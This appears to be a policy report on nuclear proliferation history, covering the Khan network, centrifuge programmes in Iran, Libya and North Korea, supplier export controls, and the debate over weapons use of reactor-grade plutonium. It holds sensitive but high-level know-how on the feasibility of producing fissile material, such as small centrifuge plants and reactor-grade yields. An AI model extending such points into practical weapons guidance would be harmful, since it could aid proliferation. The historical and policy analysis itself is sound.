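Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that it had started its centrifuge programme in 1985 and obtained blueprints through an intermediary in about 1987. It also acquired about 2,000 components, and European suppliers are thought to have trained its staff. Iran spent the first twelve years trying to get a centrifuge to work. An opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) dates Iran's first regular enrichment there to April 2006, 21 years after the programme began. Iran later produced HEU, including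 the stock enriched to 60% that it held in 2025, but it has not built a weapon.

Libya spent about as long on its programme and achieved much less. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs the programme from interviews, samples and the few surviving documents. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake from Niger by 1981, so it did not lack uranium. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never produced a working centrifuge. Khan offered his technology in January 1984, and a Libyan official turned it down as too demanding for the country. Libya bought information from him a few years later and thought it poor value.

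In 1997 Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges to Libya, along with parts for 200 more. Libya did not run one successfully until October 2000. It began to build three small cascades, but had finished none by April 2002, when it decided to move the equipment for security reasons. Libya had also ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type. Parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came, and in January 2004 inspectors found the shipments still in their boxes. After more than twenty years, Libya had not enriched any uranium.

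North Korea did far better than Libya with similar help. An American official who had read a CIA report said that Khan's network had given North Korea much the same package. Khan reportedly admitted that, mostly from the late 1990s, he shipped designs, a few assembled centrifuges and a shopping list for thousands more. According to Montgomery, North Korea chose the better of two Pakistani designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Outsiders do not know when it first produced HEU. In March 2009 the US director of national intelligence could say only that some analysts had "increasing concerns" about a secret enrichment programme there.

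North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not give the country its first bomb any sooner, though it has probably made the arsenal larger since. The contrast with Libya suggests that the buyer's own engineers and factories mattered more than what Khan sold.

### The network's exposure and the export controls that followed

American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They let the trade continue for about three years while they penetrated the network. In 2003 they had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts, intercepted after tracking its cargo from the factory in Malaysia. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its weapons programme. At about the same time, after months of denials, Pakistan confirmed that Khan had passed technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004 Malaysia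 detained Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who had helped Khan run the network.

One container of parts escaped the seizure of the ship and reached Libya in March 2004, the Mail & Guardian reported. Other goods that Libya had ordered were still missing that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, and American officials worried that someone else had them. The IAEA traced the equipment to companies and individuals in 13 countries. It also found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was electronic and therefore easy to copy.

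Export controls have usually tightened after a failure of this kind. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme, the group extended its rules to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. Khan's suppliers got around these controls by ordering parts from countries outside the group, such as Malaysia, so in April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have export controls and to outlaw private trade in weapons of mass destruction. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group also asked its members to control unlisted goods that might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. In 2011 it set stricter conditions for selling enrichment technology.

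Companies and governments also reacted to the leaks, though slowly. The Dutch government investigated Khan's activities and tightened security in its own centrifuge programme, but Germany did not learn from this. In the 1980s, at least two experts from a German company that worked with Urenco gave Iraq blueprints and advice. Iraq planned a cascade of 500 machines by 1996, but the 1991 Gulf War ended the project. Urenco then sharply restricted what consultants and contractors could see.

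### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp argues in a 2014 article that these controls rest on a mistaken premise. Many policymakers believe that, outside a few advanced countries, a state's ability to build nuclear weapons depends on what it can import, a belief Kemp calls "misguided", according to Nextgov's *Expert*.

Kemp's evidence is a history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the article, he says he examined 21 programmes and that his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British studies. Kemp found that fourteen countries had built centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Peter Jenkins, the former British ambassador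 to the IAEA, cites the article for a slightly different figure in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, saying that thirteen of the twenty had no outside help.

Kemp uses this history to argue that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge unaided, even without controlled imports. The machine dates from the 1960s, and its requirements have not changed. Ordinary engineering and machine tools, however, have improved almost everywhere. Kemp concludes that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Because a small centrifuge plant is also hard to find, other governments might not learn of it in time to interfere.

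Such a plant would also be cheap. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that makes enough HEU for one bomb a year, and that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures for a larger plant, scaled down in proportion and adjusted for inflation, give roughly $15 million to $80 million. Kemp's price is therefore plausible but near the low end, and it would look lower still if the scaling allowed for the higher unit cost of small plants.

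Kemp would keep export controls because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to take other routes to fissile material. They also force a state to develop its own machines and solve the problems that arise, which takes time. Jenkins, who largely agrees, calls them a temporary hurdle rather than a barrier, as Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer did in the 1940s.

If technology can't stop a determined state, Kemp argues, governments should work on what makes states want the bomb. They should try to reduce the threat when the motive is fear, and make nuclear weapons shameful when it is status. He offers chemical weapons as a model, saying that the few dictators who built them became outcasts and eventually fell. The comparison is weak, because the United States and the Soviet Union built the largest chemical arsenals without becoming outcasts.

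Most countries that have mastered the centrifuge have not built a bomb. Australia ran a small laboratory cascade but ended the programme in 1983 without building a pilot plant. Kemp told MIT News that such states seem content with the capability alone, and that most probably value their ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He counts nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, of which all but Iraq and Syria gave it up voluntarily or under persuasion. This count overstates the treaty's success, because Jenkins lists North Korea, which was a member until 2003, as a non-member.

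### Evidence from Libya and Iran

Libya is the hardest case for Kemp's argument. It had money, uranium and a foreign expert for about a decade, but could not make one centrifuge work. Kemp replies that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed because of their political and bureaucratic institutions. This may be right, but it makes his claim hard to refute, since almost any failure can be blamed on bad institutions. It is also a large concession, because a state that cannot organise a long engineering project cannot produce fissile material, however simple the machine.

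Libya may also have failed because its government was not trying very hard. It left centrifuge parts in their boxes, and Montgomery notes that its leaders may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. If so, Libya's failure is weak evidence of what a committed state could do.

The speed of the American project doesn't settle whether most developing countries could build centrifuges. Union Carbide's team of fifteen took only fifteen months, but they worked for one of the most experienced enrichment companies in the world and started from Zippe's results. The conclusion about non-industrial countries in the company's 1964 study supports Kemp only if those countries have advanced a long way since, as many have. Kemp's fourteen successes show that small teams can do the work, but it is an extrapolation to say that most developing countries could too.

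Iran's 21 years are also far above Kemp's average of two, though Kemp's figure covers only developing a machine, not building a plant. Montgomery blames the technology that Iran bought. Khan supplied a complicated, second-rate machine, used and broken parts, and none of the designers' tacit knowledge. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Politics also slowed Iran, which had to work in secret and suspended enrichment work for much of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments.

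Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for non-proliferation, arguing that buying from Khan tempted weak programmes into a shortcut that slowed them down. Because all the customers used the same parts, their orders gave intelligence agencies something to look for, and knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs damage Iran's plant with the Stuxnet computer virus. Matthew Kroenig disagrees and argues that help with sensitive technology is far more dangerous than ordinary nuclear assistance.

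Montgomery has good evidence that foreign help can slow a programme, but "success" is too strong a word, because most of the recipients mastered the technology given enough time. Pakistan used stolen European technology to arm itself, North Korea built its own centrifuge industry from Khan's designs, and Iran eventually produced HEU. Of the four countries, only Libya ended up with nothing.

Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than it seems, because Kemp writes about states that develop a simple centrifuge of their own and Montgomery about states that try to copy a difficult one. Montgomery uses Kemp's figures to show that copying took Pakistan longer. If both are right, export controls work best against states that look for shortcuts and may do little against a patient state that starts with a simple design.

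### Machinery, skill and political risk

In the 1970s and 1980s, the machinery for producing fissile material stopped being a barrier for industrial countries. They no longer needed a plant the size of K-25 or a secret that only the great powers had. A rich state that lost faith in its allies could probably build a small centrifuge plant within a few years, and would be held back mainly by its own judgement that a bomb was not worth the trouble.

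For countries with weaker industry or badly run governments, the barrier has changed more than it has fallen. They can buy or make the parts for much less than a diffusion plant would have cost, but they still need people who can turn the parts into a working cascade and leaders who don't interfere with their work. Libya never managed this, and Iran needed two decades. The difficulty of making fissile material therefore now lies more in tacit knowledge and management, the problems that critics of the material explanation emphasise.

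A centrifuge plant is much easier to build now than in 1970, but the political risk has grown, and a state that other governments distrust may find it harder to keep one. Pakistan faced half-hearted opposition when it built Kahuta, while Iran has faced sanctions, sabotage and military attack. According to Russia Matters, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, argued in 2026 that the war with Iran shows how enrichment can invite preventive strikes. He thinks the war set back Iran's programme but also made Iran want a weapon more.

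## Plutonium from reactors supplied for civilian or research use

Ten states, counting South Africa, have built nuclear weapons. China, South Africa and Pakistan used HEU for their first weapon. The other seven used plutonium, though for Israel this is only generally believed. India and Israel made their plutonium in reactors that other countries had supplied, and South Korea and Taiwan hoped to do the same.

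### From used fuel to separated plutonium

Every reactor that runs on uranium makes some plutonium, because uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Weapons-grade plutonium comes from fuel that has spent a short time in the reactor. Power companies leave fuel in for years to get more energy from it, so their plutonium contains more heavier isotopes. Newer weapons programmes have mostly relied on small reactors that run on natural uranium and so need no enrichment plant.

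The plutonium is spread through the used fuel along with fragments of split atoms. These fragments are so radioactive that a person standing unprotected beside fuel recently removed from a reactor would soon receive a fatal dose. Workers in a reprocessing plant must therefore separate the plutonium by remote control from behind thick shielding, and the process produces waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

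Running a reactor and reprocessing its fuel are both hard to hide. A reactor gives off a lot of heat, so satellites can pick out its cooling towers or the plume where it discharges heat, and Grape and colleagues judge reactors harder to conceal than enrichment plants. Reprocessing is also hard to explain for a country with only a few power reactors, because it makes little economic sense at that scale. But other governments may see a plant without realising what it can be used for. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* reports that American intelligence spotted North Korea's plutonium reactor in 1982 but took two more years to realise what it was suited for.

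### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology should share it for peaceful purposes. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel and trained foreign scientists. The Soviet Union also exported research reactors. Suppliers usually delivered a reactor ready to run, hoping the buyer would then not develop enrichment or reprocessing. South Africa signed an agreement with the United States in 1957, North Korea got a Soviet reactor in the early 1960s, and Iran got an American one in 1967. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) counts more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000.

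Most of this trade had no military result. Denmark, Jamaica and Peru acquired research reactors but never even developed nuclear power. Grape and colleagues write that many of the reactors used to make weapons plutonium came from Atoms for Peace, but India is the only clear example among the ten countries they studied.

Small reactors and training can still teach people the relevant skills. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann notes that from 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly practised reprocessing on material it had irradiated in its American-supplied reactor. The experiments were on a laboratory scale, and Iran never built a reprocessing plant.

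### India

Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen). India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. No inspectors checked that it kept this promise, and the IAEA did not yet exist when Canada and India made the deal.

While CIRUS was under construction, India designed and built a pilot reprocessing plant called Phoenix, with some American assistance. India had a civilian reason to build the plant, since Homi Bhabha, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, planned to use plutonium from the country's first reactors to start a later generation that would run on thorium. In 1964 CIRUS and Phoenix gave India its first weapons-grade plutonium, which India labelled "peaceful" to satisfy Canada's conditions.

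India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise of peaceful use. Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation, but by then India had the reactor, the plutonium and the people who had made it. Nothing in the terms of supply had prevented the test. India did not turn the device into deliverable weapons until the late 1980s.

### Israel

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, writes that Israel's nuclear programme in 1958 consisted only of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years, France built a much larger reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, trained Israeli scientists, gave Israel a weapon design and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967.

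France did not insist on international inspection. President de Gaulle tried to end the cooperation with Israel in 1960, but his government let French companies finish their work. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb but learned of the project only a few years after work began, and its intelligence agencies tended to underestimate Israel's progress throughout the 1960s. By the time they understood how far Israel had got, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

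Dimona is a poor example of the danger of civilian nuclear exports, though it is sometimes used as one, because a supplier that provides a weapon design knows what its customer is building. It is more useful as an example of speed, since a small country with a willing supplier needed less than a decade to get through the most difficult part of building a nuclear weapon.

### South Korea and Taiwan

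South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons programmes before they started building nuclear power stations. In the mid-1970s South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It was also buying power reactors from the United States and Canada. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up reprocessing, and the United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies and put the alliance in doubt. South Korea cancelled the French purchase in early 1976 without having separated any plutonium for a weapon.

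Taiwan got further. Canada had sold it a research reactor similar to CIRUS, this time under international inspection. Kroenig dates French help with reprocessing to 1975. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy and was counting on nuclear power to reduce its need for oil. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

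Taiwan's programme ended later than the late 1970s, the date Miller gives for both programmes. Taiwan resumed secret work in the 1980s, and in 1988, after a senior nuclear official defected, the United States made it shut down the research reactor.

Both governments relied on American protection, which is why Miller calls them easy cases, and nobody can say how much the threat to their fuel supply mattered on its own. Sweden, which had no formal alliance with the United States, offers some further support. It planned its first power reactors partly as a source of weapons plutonium, but the reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors burning enriched uranium would be cheaper to run. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices, and the fuel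 came with American inspections. Sweden's civilian programme had thus made the country dependent on a supplier that opposed a Swedish bomb.

### How suppliers changed their rules

India's test convinced the main exporters that a promise of peaceful use was not enough. In 1975 they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to show restraint in selling reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants. Each government enforces the agreement, which is not a treaty, through its own export laws. By 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that these rules and compulsory safeguards had made it very difficult for would-be nuclear weapon states to buy a complete plant for producing fissile material.

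During the 1970s, the United States also opposed sales of reprocessing and enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In each case it blocked at least part of the sale or obtained stricter safeguards. West Germany still helped Brazil with both technologies.

Pressure from suppliers delayed Pakistan's reprocessing plant by more than twenty years, but Pakistan meanwhile turned to centrifuges. Canada had sold Pakistan a power reactor, KANUPP, under IAEA inspection. After India's test, Canada demanded inspection of all Pakistan's nuclear facilities, and ended its cooperation when Pakistan refused. France then pulled out of a contract for the reprocessing plant, which Pakistan did not finish on its own until the early 2000s.

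Canada's demand that Pakistan accept full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, later became the general rule. Older agreements usually covered only the plant or fuel that the supplier had sold, so a buyer could run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. The United States made full-scope safeguards a condition of its nuclear exports in 1978, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not do so until 1992, and in the meantime a buyer could look for a less demanding seller. In 2008 the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

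### Whether civilian help causes proliferation

Fuhrmann argues that these controls do not go far enough. In the data on cooperation agreements, countries that receive peaceful nuclear help are more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, particularly if they also face a military threat. This is true even of help that most governments regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

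Kroenig makes a narrower claim about what he calls sensitive assistance: helping a state design or build weapons, supplying it with large amounts of weapons-grade material, or helping it with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He leaves out research and power reactors, and at an event summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) he argued that help with an ordinary power reactor was less of a threat. In his study of 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, sensitive assistance raises a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about eightfold, and a little more than fourfold among states that already have a weapons programme.

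These multiples come from very few cases. Of the nine states in the study that acquired weapons, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig lists twelve recipients, and four of them have built weapons, including North Korea, which tested a bomb after the study period. Some of the coding is also debatable. Kroenig says Egypt failed because nobody would help it, but he also lists French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980. He counts India as unassisted, although it used a Canadian reactor and had American help with reprocessing.

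Kroenig tries to correct for differences between recipients and other states by comparing countries with similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, which raises the estimated effect to about thirteenfold. He has no direct measure of how much each government wanted a bomb. A government that badly wanted one would have looked harder for help, so motive may explain part of the effect.

Miller instead asks whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek or acquire weapons. The table gives his main comparisons, which begin in the 1940s or 1950s. In every row except the first, a country counts as having a power programme if it has a power reactor running or under construction.

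| | With nuclear power | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, counting only running reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 15% | 52% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the state faced US sanctions | 29% | 9% |

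The difference in the second row, which seems to support the usual fear about nuclear power, is no longer statistically significant once Miller accounts for the fact that countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. The last two rows support his explanation that power programmes attract scrutiny and sanctions. The intelligence figures need some care, because American agencies also overestimated programmes far more often in countries with nuclear power. They may have been more suspicious of those countries rather than better informed about them.

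The first two rows are also based on few cases. The percentages imply that the first compares one new weapons programme (Argentina's) with fourteen, and the second compares four with eleven. Numbers this small cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they make it unlikely that nuclear power is a common cause of weapons programmes, especially as 28 countries began building or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb.

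Miller's result does not refute Fuhrmann's, because the two measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor, so Miller counts them as having no programme. Miller also leaves out research reactors, the kind that mattered in India and Taiwan. Both could be right if a research reactor and training give a country useful skills with little political downside, while a power programme also makes it depend on foreign fuel.

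According to Gibbons's *Supply to Deny*, after 1974 most major suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and this persuaded states to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The approach had mixed results in North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union offered it power reactors in return. The inspections that eventually followed exposed false statements about its plutonium, but the Soviet Union never built the reactors, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

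This leverage also depends on who sells the reactors. In 2017, only four of the about sixty reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, and Russia had become the leading exporter. Russia has long taken back used fuel from the reactors it supplies, which keeps the plutonium out of the customer's reach, but Miller doubts that Russia will always be as strict as it was.

### The record of safeguarded power reactors

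No state is known to have built its first weapon with plutonium from the fuel of a power reactor under safeguards. Inspectors can count fuel rods, which are much easier to track than the powders and liquids in a reprocessing plant. A state that took the fuel would still need a reprocessing plant, and it would risk losing its fuel supply and the electricity from an expensive power station. A small reactor built for the purpose costs far less and makes plutonium that weapon designers prefer, though how much that preference matters is disputed. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that diverting material from commercial plants is neither the easiest nor the most efficient route to a weapon.

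Few states seeking weapons have had the opportunity to divert fuel from power reactors, so the record is less reassuring than it sounds. Of the seventeen states that Miller counts as seeking weapons since 1954, only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began, and historians dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. South Africa's first power station opened in 1984, about five years after the country had enough HEU for a device. Most of the others chose their route to fissile material before they had any used power-reactor fuel to divert.

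The claim also holds only because of its exact wording. France used the same reactors to make electricity and weapons plutonium, but they were not under safeguards. One of Pakistan's tests in May 1998 may have used plutonium, though nobody has confirmed this. Grape and colleagues note that the country's only domestic source of plutonium at the time was KANUPP, an inspected power reactor. Pakistan's first weapons used HEU in any case. In 1990 Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to take HEU from safeguarded research-reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the effort.

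North Korea comes closest to being an exception. It called its plutonium plant a power reactor, but satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connecting it to the grid. Inspectors monitored the reactor's used fuel from 1994 until the end of 2002, when North Korea expelled them. It then separated the plutonium and tested its first bomb in 2006. Monitoring had kept the plutonium out of a weapon for eight years, but the fuel was still in the country when the government stopped caring about being caught.

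## The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Civilian nuclear power stations have produced most of the world's plutonium, and specialists have argued for half a century about whether it would work in a weapon. The answer matters because several countries have separated large amounts of it from used fuel. If it is usable, their governments have already done the hardest part of a weapons programme; otherwise, they would still need to run a reactor specially to make better material.

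### The grades and the trouble with heavier isotopes

The heavier isotopes form when plutonium-239 absorbs further neutrons in the reactor. The table gives the modern American grades.

| Grade | Plutonium-239 | Plutonium-240 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade | About 93% or more | Under 7% |
| Fuel-grade | 80% to 93% | 7% to 19% |
| Reactor-grade | Under 80% | 19% or more |

The middle grade dates only from the 1970s. Before then, American officials called everything with more than 7% plutonium-240 reactor-grade.

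The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) lists three problems that isotopes other than plutonium-239 cause for weapon makers. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Plutonium-238 gives off a lot of heat. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, whose gamma rays endanger anyone who handles the material. Half the plutonium-241 decays in 14 years, so power-reactor plutonium grows more hazardous in storage.

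### The case that it is usable

American weapon designers have said for decades that these problems do not rule out a weapon. Robert Selden, who worked on the Nth Country Experiment, wrote in 1976 that the idea of "denatured" plutonium, unfit for explosives, was "fallacious". J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1972, concluded in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (Mark 1993) that terrorists or a state close to building a bomb could make a significantly damaging explosive with plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel. The US National Academy of Sciences agreed in 1994, when it advised the government on surplus weapons plutonium.

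In 1997 the Department of Energy concluded that even if the chain reaction began at the worst possible moment, a relatively simple device would yield one or a few kilotons. A one-kiloton bomb would have about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's radius of destruction, and so would devastate about a ninth of the area. The department also concluded that advanced nuclear states could use reactor-grade plutonium to make weapons broadly comparable to their existing ones.

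Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because the department cites a secret report by the Livermore laboratory. But some of the people who reached them were veteran weapons designers, and Mark wrote that the relevant information had long been public.

### What the 1962 test can settle

In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in Nevada to learn whether the material would work. It declassified that fact in July 1977. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released more details on 27 June 1994, according to Chemical and Engineering News' *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*.

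The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* says that the test was successful, that its yield was below 20 kilotons and that Britain supplied the plutonium. The department withholds the exact yield, the amount of plutonium and its isotopic composition because it thinks these would help other countries build weapons. A yield below 20 kilotons could mean a weak explosion or one larger than Hiroshima's.

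Most of the argument arises because the plutonium's composition is undisclosed. The department has never said whether it uses "reactor-grade" in the modern sense or in the looser sense of 1962, so the plutonium could have been what is now called fuel-grade. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium…?* (Jones 2013) collects the competing estimates. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, put the plutonium-240 content at 12%, relying on an unnamed private source. The World Nuclear Association's figures imply 13% to 14%. John Carlson and colleagues at Australia's safeguards office first placed the material near weapons-grade, and the office later suggested 14% to 18%.

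Jones argues that the plutonium in the test contained 20% to 23% plutonium-240, which would make it reactor-grade by today's definition too. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Hanford for plutonium with 20% plutonium-240. Hanford's fuel kept rupturing, and the site gave up after about two years, having reached only 15%. Jones infers that the United States would have had no reason to ask Britain for anything lower. Britain was then testing fuel for its future power stations, and some of that fuel had been in reactors long enough to reach 20% to 23%. Mark also said in 1993 that the test had used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available.

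This is better evidence than an anonymous source, but it is circumstantial. It depends on a recollection from three decades later and on a guess about why the Americans turned to Britain. Jones calls the lower estimates "obviously not true", but the evidence doesn't justify that much certainty.

The exact figure matters less than either side suggests. Even 23% is well below the figure for fuel from modern power reactors, which Jones puts at the equivalent of more than 30%, so the test did not directly show that such plutonium works. But proving that the test used fuel-grade material would not show that reactor-grade plutonium fails. The Department of Energy relies on its whole record of nuclear tests, including the 1962 explosion, and on its ability to predict results.

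### The case against

Critics of this view come mainly from the nuclear industry, reactor research and safeguards. George Stanford, a reactor physicist writing for The Science Council, calls the widespread worry about reactor-grade plutonium "overblown". He also defended a reprocessing plan that the US government announced in 2006, arguing that it would always leave the plutonium mixed with other elements, making it useless for weapons "without further processing". That qualification matters because a state able to reprocess used fuel already has much of the skill and equipment needed for further separation.

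The physicist Alexander DeVolpi suspected the government of deception over the 1962 test. In *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, he also accuses some campaigners of quoting Mark selectively to support "unfounded alarmism". Mark's paper appeared in two versions. The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group, published the first in 1990, and the second was revised at the Department of Energy's request. DeVolpi's complaint about selective quotation is fair if true, but it isn't evidence against the department's own assessment.

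The critics' best evidence is that governments have preferred weapons-grade plutonium. According to the Department of Energy, every state that had built plutonium weapons by 1997 had chosen to make weapons-grade material for them, sometimes at great expense. In the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium, which would make little sense if the two grades were equally good for weapons.

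Jones replies that nobody has built a weapon from laser-enriched uranium either, yet no one doubts that such a weapon would work. This is a sound answer to the claim that reactor-grade plutonium cannot explode, but it does not explain why governments have spent so much to avoid using it. The Department of Energy says the reason is radiation, which would have required the United States to build costly remote-controlled factories to protect workers and would also have raised concerns about military personnel who handled the weapons. American law also forbids the military to use plutonium from licensed commercial reactors.

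### Impossible, unreliable or unattractive

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims. One of them, that reactor-grade plutonium cannot explode, is almost certainly wrong. The Department of Energy considers all plutonium usable in weapons except nearly pure plutonium-238, which is too hot for a stable weapon. Ordinary power-reactor fuel contains no such plutonium.

The claim that reactor-grade plutonium is unreliable is partly right. A state with a simple weapon design could not predict the yield well, which would matter to a military planner who wanted to destroy a particular target. It would matter much less to a terrorist group. A government that wanted a few weapons to deter an attack might also accept the uncertainty if the alternative was having none.

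There is good evidence that reactor-grade plutonium is unattractive to a state with other options. A state starting from nothing would do better to build a small reactor of its own or centrifuges. But a state that already has tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium has to choose between using worse material now and waiting several years for better material. Few governments have faced that choice, so the historical preference for weapons-grade plutonium is weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis.

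The IAEA does not try to settle the dispute and applies the same significant quantity to every grade of plutonium, exempting only plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238. This may overstate the appeal of power-reactor plutonium to a professional weapons programme, but understating it would be far more dangerous.

### The American turn against reprocessing

In the early 1970s, governments expected the nuclear industry to reprocess used fuel routinely and burn the plutonium in new reactors. After India's 1974 nuclear test, American officials began to think that this plan would spread bomb material around the world. President Ford announced in October 1976 that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as a necessary part of nuclear power, and in April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely.

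The dispute about grades was central to this decision because plutonium fuel would have been much less dangerous if nobody could use it in a bomb. *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection of expert statements compiled by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, includes a 1977 warning that commercial use would expose "material directly usable for weapons" to diversion and theft. It also includes a speech in which Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dismissed the idea that reactor-grade plutonium was unsuitable for weapons as an "old notion". The government declassified the 1962 test three months after Carter's announcement, which helped the president's case.

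Britain, France, Russia and Japan continued reprocessing. They expected a new type of reactor, the breeder, to need large amounts of plutonium, but few countries built breeders, so separated plutonium piled up. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the declared civilian total at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. Only about 146 tonnes was under international safeguards. The table, from *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), shows where the declared plutonium was held, including material owned by foreign customers.

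| Country | Separated civilian plutonium, tonnes | Plutonium in used civilian fuel, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 31 |
| France | 113.7 | 312 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 208 |
| United States | 49.4 | 841 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 191 |
| Germany | 0.0 | 131 |
| Belgium | Under 0.05 | 50 |
| Switzerland | Under 0.002 | 24 |

Most of the United States' 49.4 tonnes is surplus from weapons. The other countries held about 330 tonnes, or some 41,000 significant quantities. A large nuclear industry need not leave behind a stock of separated plutonium. Germany's 131 tonnes, for example, are still in used fuel.

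*Confronting the Paradox in Plutonium Policies*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls the major powers' plutonium policies contradictory. The United States and Russia declared about 100 tonnes of weapons plutonium surplus and planned to make it harder to reuse, while civilian plants were separating more plutonium that a state or terrorist group could use in a weapon. The criticism is persuasive if power-reactor plutonium can be used in weapons at all, even if weapons-grade plutonium is better.

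### Japan's stock

Japan owns far more separated plutonium than any other state without nuclear weapons. Its Cabinet Office reports 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, of which 21.7 tonnes were in Britain, 12.8 in France and 9.9 in Japan. The amount in Japan had grown from 8.6 tonnes a year earlier because France sent back 1.3 tonnes as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium for power reactors. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan is the fissile isotopes 239 and 241, so the stock as a whole is reactor-grade.

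The Japanese government's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 it has promised to reduce the stock. Japan used no plutonium in 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected one power station to use about 0.7 tonnes in the 2026 financial year, and at that rate the existing stock would last about sixty years. The commission also expected construction of the large Rokkasho reprocessing plant to finish that year, though the plant would not yet recover any plutonium. Once the plant starts doing so, Japan will have to use plutonium much faster to keep its promise.

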